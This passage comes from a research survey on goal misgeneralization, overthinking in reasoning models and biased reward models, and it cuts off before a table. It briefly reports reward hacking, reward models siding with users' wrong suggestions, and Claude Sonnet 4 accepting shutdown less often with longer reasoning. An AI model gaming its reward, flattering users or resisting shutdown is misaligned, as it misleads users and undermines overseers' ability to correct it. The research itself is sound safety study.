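Whether filtering helps therefore depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose irrelevant text causes a wrong answer in 20% of the prompts that contain it, and a filter prevents all of these errors but deletes something essential from 4% of all prompts. The filter reduces errors overall only if more than a fifth of prompts contain irrelevant text. Showing the model the original prompt alongside the filtered one would restore the deleted facts, but also the irrelevant text.

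A filter can also remove helpful text that contains no part of the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top answers included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the main language in Russia is Russian, the top answers included "Spanish". A strict filter would delete the sentence about Russia.

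A model trained to pick out the useful passages can still see the whole prompt. Lee and colleagues tried this training on Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose average score with near misses was 24.6. Changing the prompt raised the score to 25.0, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the helpful information brought it to 33.4, so most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers.

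### Longer reasoning about easy questions

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning models do worse when they reason for longer. They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a given amount of reasoning and told the model to use all of it. In the natural version, they let the model choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

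The simplest task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are. In between come up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code. The answer is always two. Another task asks the model to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, and a third uses logic puzzles in which the clues determine who occupies which position. In the controlled version, the clear changes were:

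| Task | Worse with more reasoning | Better with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probability statements | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B |
| Counting, with code | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 |
| Grades, no examples given | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B |
| Logic puzzles | None | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o3-mini |

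Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on counting questions that contained distracting probability statements, and to about 80% on those that contained distracting code. Its written reasoning often reached the simple answer, then returned to the distractors. The OpenAI models improved on the questions with code, but they started lower and remained less accurate than Opus 4 even after its decline.

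OpenAI's o3 had a different weakness. It tended to attempt a famous puzzle when given a trivial question that looked like one. Gema and colleagues wrote such questions, including one that mentions shared birthdays in "a room" and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant text made o3 more accurate, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognise.

When Opus 4 predicted students' grades, longer reasoning shifted it from a sensible assumption toward spurious cues. Study hours are the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades, and Opus 4's predictions mostly followed them when it did no reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions followed sleep and stress more, which are plausible influences on grades but predicted little in this dataset. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the predictions stayed close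 to study hours at every reasoning length. Such examples removed the decline in accuracy for every model except o3-mini.

Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers about itself. On questions about being shut down, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

In the natural version, where models set their own reasoning length, all nine did worse on the logic puzzles when they reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that models are more prone to overthinking in this setup. But a model may write more because its attempt is already going badly. The controlled version is better evidence because the experimenter sets the length, and in that version no model clearly did worse on the puzzles with longer reasoning.

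### A derivation of take-the-best

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, offers a theory of when to stop reasoning. The agent in it doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. It represents this reliability by a number *τ*, the precision, and is uncertain about its value. It examines cues one at a time and stops when another would raise its expected free energy, a quantity from a theory of perception and action called active inference. The benefit of the *k*th cue is

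$$\Delta G(k)=I(s;c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})-I(\tau;c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

where *s* is what the agent wants to know and *I* is the information that the new cue *c* adds to the earlier ones. Learning about *s* counts as a gain, and learning about *τ* counts as a cost. If the agent is uncertain enough about *τ*, the cost eventually exceeds the gain and it should leave the remaining cues unused. Under a further condition on the cues, it should take them in order of validity, like take-the-best.

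Bogdan also proves that the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best if each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. The weight of a cue with validity *v* is log(*v*/(1 − *v*)). Validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 give weights of 2.94, 1.39 and 0.62, which meet the condition. Ignoring the later cues then does no harm, as with the weights of 4, 2 and 1 in the city example, but the proof doesn't show that it helps.

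Stopping can only help by avoiding the downside of learning about *τ*, which is not a loss of accuracy. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead, so it does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns only expected payoff.

Bogdan's simpler version, where *s* is yes or no and the agent is unsure of its prior probability, also has a problem. The cues there depend on the prior only through *s*, so a cue can never reveal more about the prior than about *s*. If a cue is right 90% of the time and every prior is equally likely, the cue adds 0.37 units of information about *s* and 0.12 about the prior. The formula therefore implies that another cue never does harm. Yet Bogdan reports a numerical search in which the agent stops after one cue in 40 of 1,875 settings, and after none in others. The main version avoids this problem because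 its cues also depend directly on *τ*. But its proof assumes that the penalty for each further cue stays above some fixed amount, whereas an agent normally learns less about its own reliability from each new cue.

Bogdan applies the theory to language models by treating each reasoning step as a cue. The analogy is loose because a reasoning step reworks the prompt and adds no new observation. The experiment may still be informative about language models even if the theorem does not explain its result.

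### What counted as accurate

Bogdan preregistered the prediction and the analysis. Seven models answered each of 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses. The instructions ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps or without a limit. Fourteen questions, such as simple multiplications, had definite answers. The other 31 were highly uncertain, and 20 of these were forecasts of unprecedented events.

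On the uncertain questions, accuracy fell 12.7 points, from 77.1% for direct answers to an average of 64.4% across the four reasoning instructions. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimates the fall at 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. On the questions with definite answers, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

The effect was clear in only three of the seven models, all of them Qwen models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two frontier systems in the study, showed an effect in the same direction, but neither result was conclusive alone. Mistral 7B showed no clear effect, and the smallest model, Phi-3.5, did better when told to reason. None of the seven was a specialised reasoning model like those in Gema's study. When Bogdan also let the effect of reasoning vary from question to question, the probability of an overall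 effect in the predicted direction dropped to 93.5%, just below the 95% that the main test required.

The larger difficulty is that Bogdan scored an answer to the uncertain questions as correct only if the model chose "cannot be determined". A model that always chose this option, perhaps because it had learned to refuse such questions, would score 100%. The 17.3-point fall in accuracy therefore means only that models chose it less often.

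Committing is not always a mistake. One forecast in the design asks whether governments or others will deploy geoengineering at planetary scale before 2040. Nobody knows, but a forecaster could reasonably consider it unlikely and answer "no", and the scoring would mark that wrong. Another example invents a type of sequence called a "fnobel", in which each term must satisfy

$$a_{k+1}\le a_k\left(1+\tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

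The question is whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel "of order 1". Every term satisfies the inequality, so "yes" is a sensible answer, but the definition never explains "order". In a pilot, Bogdan said longer reasoning had revealed that the question had no answer.

The results on questions with definite answers rule out a general loss of competence, but reasoning may still have made models more willing to commit to an answer on any question. Testing this would have required questions where "cannot be determined" is offered but wrong. If models were more willing to commit in general, reasoning would make them choose that option less often on these questions too, which would raise their accuracy there and lower it on the uncertain questions.

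### When more reasoning helps

Bogdan argues that reasoning hurts when a model cannot tell how reliable its evidence is. The grades task fits this explanation well, because without examples the model cannot check whether sleep matters more than study, and a longer argument can make either seem important. Given a few real grades, the model can check this, and the decline disappears.

The counting task doesn't fit, because counting an apple and an orange involves no uncertainty. But it takes only one step, so a model told to keep reasoning has little left to work on except the distractors. By contrast, a five-by-five logic puzzle can take 25 deductions and an eight-by-eight puzzle 64, and the model can check each one against the clues. With larger reasoning budgets, o3 improved clearly only on the eight-by-eight puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues.

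Longer reasoning seems to help when the task still has useful steps to take and gives the model something to check them against. Earlier studies that Bogdan cites support this. They found that step-by-step reasoning helped mostly in mathematical and symbolic tasks, and that extra steps did harm in planning tasks where the model had no reliable way to verify a plan. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because when given the same pieces of code, Claude models got worse at counting fruit as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's models got better.

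## Game agents that learn the wrong goal

A language model that gets distracted usually gives a wrong answer. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions earn a reward, can also fail by skilfully doing something nobody wanted. Games are convenient for studying this because researchers can move the object that earns the reward and see whether the agent still goes to it.

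### The coin at the end of the level

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game, to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The only reward is for getting the coin. The level ends when the character gets the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

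In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on new ones with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin and got it only by running into it by chance. In training, an agent that ignored the coin would still get it by reaching the end. The researchers later expanded this work into the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues that defined goal misgeneralization.

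An agent can fail in this way and still get the coin often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Most of the coins were on the way. The difference of 3.63 points could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

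### Past the wall

"Run to the end" only roughly describes what the agent learned. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates help train the actor, so one might expect both to have learned the same proxy goal.

Langosco and colleagues first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned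 to assign high value to the wall. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to quantify the difference between pursuing the wrong goal and losing a skill. Their method estimates whether a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some square, with occasional mistakes, or from a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as paths to the correct goal. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.0674. The method told the two kinds of failure apart, but on paths that the researchers had constructed to be clear examples, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

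### A few misplaced coins

A little variety in training made a large difference in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. At 2%, agents missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in this game.

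Training doesn't have to include every coin position the agent will meet later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. It learned to get coins anywhere, including the 80% of the level where it had never seen one. Apparently the agent needed training examples that distinguished the coin from the end of the level, and coins slightly out of place were enough.

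Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without further reward from the game. Their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, collected images from 50 levels with the coin moved and compared them with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate goals, which turned out to be getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical image for each, and this choice supplies one bit of information. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

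These figures are clearly above the crude policy's 55.50%, but the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also needs images from the new conditions before the agent acts in them, and the demonstration covers only one game.

### Corners and keys

Koch and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. This experiment was the forerunner of the cheese maze experiment described earlier.

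In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, but it learned the proxy goal of collecting keys, which it needed to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

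Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy goal if the proxy is simpler than the real goal, gives more frequent feedback, or is easier to predict. "Move right" is a simple goal, much as a background is a simple cue for an image classifier. Collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

Neither explanation is enough to predict what an agent will do when two visible features of the rewarded object appear on separate objects. To test this, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which suggests that it had learned colour and ignored shape.

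### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that preference with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They found that the original comparison was uneven because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems only about 20%. They therefore drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it many times.

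Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents seemed to follow shape and chose the line, while others seemed to follow colour and chose the gem.

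Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the way a computer stores colour. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either grid. On a black background, this is what each grid contains:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
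| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

Suppose an agent has learned to use only the green grid. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it can detect only the gem, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour to shape. If the line is green instead, the agent can detect both objects and may choose the line because of its shape. An agent that uses only the red grid would do the reverse. Both grids work equally well in training, so which one an agent learns to use is arbitrary.

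If this explanation is right, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer yellow gems to red lines. They did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. Something else must also affect the choice, and a few agents were far from the general pattern.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for more of these outliers by training another 512 agents, this time to reach a white line. One strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though its navigation was unimpaired. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in pure red, green or blue. A finding about one trained agent may therefore not hold for another, even if the two differ only in their random seed.

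### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents discussed so far each trained on a single task, but language models and many other systems train in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what an agent keeps from an earlier stage when a later one rewards something else.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through 8-by-8 mazes and reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Reaching the object earned a reward, and each step that didn't reach it brought a small penalty, which encouraged the agents to be quick. The 12 possible goals were a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black goals. They ended up with 12 agents that had one stage of training and 96 that had two.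 They trained another 190 agents in mazes with a second object that earned no reward.

Each test maze contained two objects, and Brown and Young recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and tested each pair 100 times. The rewards in training gave the agents no basis for choosing between most of these objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

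To check, they gave each object a score for each agent, such that the agent's probability of choosing object *A* over object *B* was

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

where *s* is the score. If an agent usually chose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*, no set of scores could describe it. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted its preferred object in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, leaving out near-ties. This shows that the agents' choices were mostly consistent, so one can sensibly talk about what an agent values. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the choices from the training alone, because the scores came from the same agent's other choices.

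In the scores, shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the usual result with yellow lines and gems. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Agents kept goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though the second stage had rewarded neither. Agents that had learned more features pursued a wider range of objects.

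Having already learned one feature could also make an agent learn less about a new one. When an agent first learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Red was already enough to find the new goal, so the agent had less to gain from learning the shape. The image classifiers that learned the background first likewise learned less about the birds. The order of training therefore mattered when the two goals shared a feature.

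### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model tracks ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and adjusts them as if they were being trained to earn the reward. It doesn't simulate the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters.

Write *φ* for the list of an object's features and *w* for the ten numbers. The object's value is

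$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where *S* is a grid of numbers that sets how readily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects another. The higher the value, the likelier the agent is to go to the object. Training on a goal moves its value to a fixed target, 1/*τ*. If there is no second object in the maze and training runs to completion, the new numbers are

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

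The fraction contains the gap between the target and the goal's current value, and the rest of the formula divides the change among the goal's features. When the gap is small, the total change is small.

Suppose the target is 2, all values start at zero, and the agent learns every feature equally readily without affecting the others:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
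| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. It needs only 1 more to reach the target, so red and cross each gain 0.5. The diamond keeps its value of 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If this agent then chooses between a blue diamond and a blue cross, with blue worth nothing, the diamond is worth 1 and the cross 0.5. The agent will choose the diamond about 62% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded a cross. It would prefer the cross if the two stages were swapped.

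Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 settings, which were shared by all 298 agents. The model then identified the preferred object in 87.71% of cases that weren't near-ties, or 79.03% on a measure that leaves out runs where the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents they used to fit the model. But on a measure of the gap between predicted and actual choices, the model did almost as well with agents it had not been fitted to, scoring 0.153 compared with 0.151 (lower is better). When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two, though less accurately.

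On the same measure, guessing scored 0.368, and a version that considered only the last stage scored 0.204, worse than the full model, so earlier training clearly matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, though it can change a particular agent's preferences considerably.

The main limitation is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that another seed could have produced different preferences. The averages over many agents are more reliable than any single case because the same features appear in many combinations. But all the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, so the ranking of shapes above colours may not hold for other networks or algorithms.

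### Levels that separate two goals

Brown and Young predict which goal an agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask under what conditions training allows an agent to learn the wrong goal. In their theory, they first sort levels by whether they can expose a given proxy goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example, since the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. So is a maze where walls block every path to the cheese, because every policy gets zero reward for the intended goal.

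A level is distinguishing if a policy can be best for the proxy goal and still fall short on the intended goal by more than a set amount *C*. Such levels are the conflict cases from earlier sections, and they include most mazes where the cheese is not in the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write *α* for the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* for their share after deployment. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, *β* is larger than *α*. The shift is dangerous when *α* is close to zero and *β* is close to one, so the agent rarely meets a conflict in training but meets one on nearly every level after deployment.

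### Why a high average is not enough

Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average reward over the training levels. In practice, training never finds the best policy, so in the theory it may stop at any policy whose average reward is within some tolerance *ε* of the best. Rewards in each level run from 0 to 1.

The first theorem says that if *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and falls short by more than *βC* after deployment. To prove it, take a policy that is best for the proxy goal in every level and does badly on the intended goal wherever the two conflict. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so

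$$\text{average loss in training}\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1\;=\;\alpha\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

and the policy passes. After deployment it loses more than *C* in a share *β* of the levels, which gives the shortfall of more than *βC*.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, and a policy passes training if its average reward is within 2% of the best policy's. Let the best policy earn 1 in every maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't, so it averages 0.99 and passes. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes after deployment, the mouse's average drops to 0.10.

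Keeping the share of distinguishing levels above the tolerance doesn't guarantee safety either. If 10% of the mazes are distinguishing and the tolerance is still 2%, a mouse that always goes to the corner would fail, but one that goes there in only a fifth of the distinguishing mazes would lose 0.02 on average and pass.

The theorem proves only that training can end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on what the network learns easily, which the theory doesn't cover.

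### Minimax expected regret

The alternative is to train for minimax expected regret. A policy's regret on a level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy. An imaginary adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the policy the highest average regret, and the goal of training is to find the policy for which this maximum is lowest. This resembles group DRO, the method used to train bird classifiers on their worst group, except that nobody has to label the groups in advance.

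The second theorem says that any policy within *ε* of the best possible on this criterion will also be within *ε* of the best possible average reward after deployment, whatever the share of distinguishing levels. The proof is short. Write Λ for a mix of levels and *G*(*π*, Λ) for the average regret of a policy *π* on that mix. Then

$$G(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi,\Lambda)\;\le\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi',\Lambda)+\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon$$

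The first step holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix. The second follows from the definition of being within *ε* of the best. The last holds because the agent can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally, with zero regret, in every level.

In the example, the adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. The mouse's regret would be 1, fifty times the tolerance, so it could not pass.

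Using regret instead of reward matters because an adversary that minimised the mouse's reward could choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. Every policy earns nothing there, so the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose them.

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen. It weakens if the agent can't observe everything about its level, because then there may be no single policy that is best on every level. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the highest regret.

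### How many conflict levels it takes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with shares ranging from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

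Standard training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until the right goal and the proxy goal required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the dish game, agents learned the right goal once that share reached about 1%. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy goal effectively on the others, so they had not lost their skills.

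These thresholds vary by task. Two per cent made a large difference in CoinRun, while the bird classifiers still relied heavily on the background with 5% conflict cases. The dish game needed the fewest distinguishing levels of the three games, even though its design favoured the proxy goal by showing the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once.

To approximate minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, finds these levels by sampling from the ordinary training mix. The other, ACCEL, also edits copies of its stored levels, for instance by moving a wall, so one useful level can lead to many more.

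In the corner and dish games, both methods raised the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the corner game, every version tested learned the right goal when 1% of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. Standard training needed 10%. The extra computing doubled the length of a run in either game, from about 40 minutes to about 80.

ACCEL with exact regret values gave the best results. It resisted goal misgeneralization in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated those values using a separate program that found the best possible route through each maze. Most real tasks have no such program, and if one existed, it might be simpler to use it instead of the agent.

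The methods failed when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, because they had none to find or copy. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. A designer who doesn't know the proxy goal therefore needs edits that vary many features of a level, in the hope that changing one of them separates the two goals.

Agents that succeeded in most mazes could still fail when the cheese was in certain positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent from each method and tested it in a single maze, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods got the cheese in more of the positions, but some still failed in others.

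### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than standard training when it had to estimate regret. The estimate was the highest reward the agent had earned in a level minus its current reward there. This works if the agent sometimes does well by luck. But the distinguishing levels had only three chests, and an agent busy collecting keys was unlikely to open them quickly by chance.

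Suppose the best possible reward in such a level is 0.9, but the agent has never earned more than 0.5 and still earns 0.5. Its true regret is 0.4, but its estimated regret is zero, so the method treats the level as mastered and drops it. Prioritising levels by estimated regret can therefore move training away from those that would correct the goal. This problem seems to have affected ACCEL more than the simpler method because ACCEL had fewer constraints on filling its store with the wrong levels.

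Even exact calculations of regret would depend on a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the intended goal in distinguishing levels, including the very rare ones. This is easy to ensure when a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, because a program can check whether the mouse has reached it. In more realistic tasks, designers are most likely to overlook something in the rare cases. If the reward is wrong there, an agent that does what the designer intended may appear to have high regret, and the method will then train it intensively on those cases until it no longer behaves as intended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty.

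## Reward models built to discard irrelevant features

A program can check whether a simulated mouse has reached the cheese, but nobody can write one that checks whether an answer to an open-ended question is helpful. Developers of language models therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, its scores reward the language model for exploiting that shortcut.

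### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that they assign high probability to the choices people made. The Bradley–Terry model, the formula Brown and Young used for their maze agents, turns the scores into probabilities, with answers in place of objects. If answer *A* scores one point more than answer *B*, the formula gives *A* a 73% chance of being preferred.

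In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People usually don't check the answers at this stage, so nothing corrects a high score for a bad answer. Training also pushes the language model towards such answers, including kinds that never appeared in the comparisons. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

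The game agents learned a proxy goal even though their reward was correct. Here the reward itself is wrong, so a language model can maximise it perfectly and still fail at the intended task. A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the language model's word probabilities move far from their starting values. This limits reward hacking but can also reduce how much the language model improves.

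### What reward models favour

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as padding or list formatting. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

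A strong preference isn't always an error. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models and people disagreed least on that feature. In a sample of the training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, so the models seem to have turned a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference.

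A small amount of bad data can make a reward model prefer irrelevant formatting. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data in which 0.7% of the pairs wrongly favoured bold text and 1.4% wrongly favoured lists. The model then preferred the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time.

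In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. The oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Hedging a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

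All five models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a model had judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then sided with the user 23.7% to 63.3% of the time.

### The information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to prevent such biases without listing them. Their reward model has to squeeze each answer into a compact internal code before scoring it, in the hope that irrelevant features won't fit. The method is called the information bottleneck, and it looks for the code that maximises

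$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here *X* is the pair of answers, *S* is the code and *Y* is the human choice. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, which can be measured in bits. The first term rewards a code that predicts which answer people chose. The second penalises whatever else the code reveals about the answers, and *β* sets how heavily each extra bit is penalised. When *β* is zero, the code is under no pressure to compress, and as *β* grows, it has to leave more out.

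Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM approximates them. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers with some random noise added. Training penalises the distribution of these numbers for departing from a fixed bell curve, which is the same for every answer. If the distribution always matched that curve exactly, the numbers would carry no information about the answer, so training favours a departure only when it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

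### InfoRM's results

Miao and colleagues ran a simulation with a large reward model in place of the human, so that they could measure the true quality of each answer. They flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators, then trained smaller reward models on these labels. With a standard reward model, the true score fell late in training while the learned score kept rising, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising.

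They then trained the reward models on real human comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On prompts asking for help, the model trained with InfoRM beat the one trained with a standard reward model 54.5% of the time, lost 12.0%, and tied the rest. The strongest competing method on these prompts averaged the weights of several reward models. InfoRM beat it by 41.1% to 25.5%, but the result was almost even on prompts from other sources, at 30.3% to 29.2%.

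GPT-4 is an imperfect judge for this purpose. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges, including the related GPT-4o, also disagree with people about length and vagueness. However, InfoRM led to shorter answers than the standard reward model did, so a preference for longer answers can't explain InfoRM's wins.

The follow-up study, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison with four language models. InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on comparisons like those in training. It was more accurate on four other benchmarks for every language model, by 0.4 to 6.2 points, as one would expect if it relied less on accidental patterns in the training data.

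The results were weaker against a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On prompts asking for help, InfoRM won easily with all four language models. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, it lost with two of them. The table gives the percentage of these prompts on which InfoRM won and lost:

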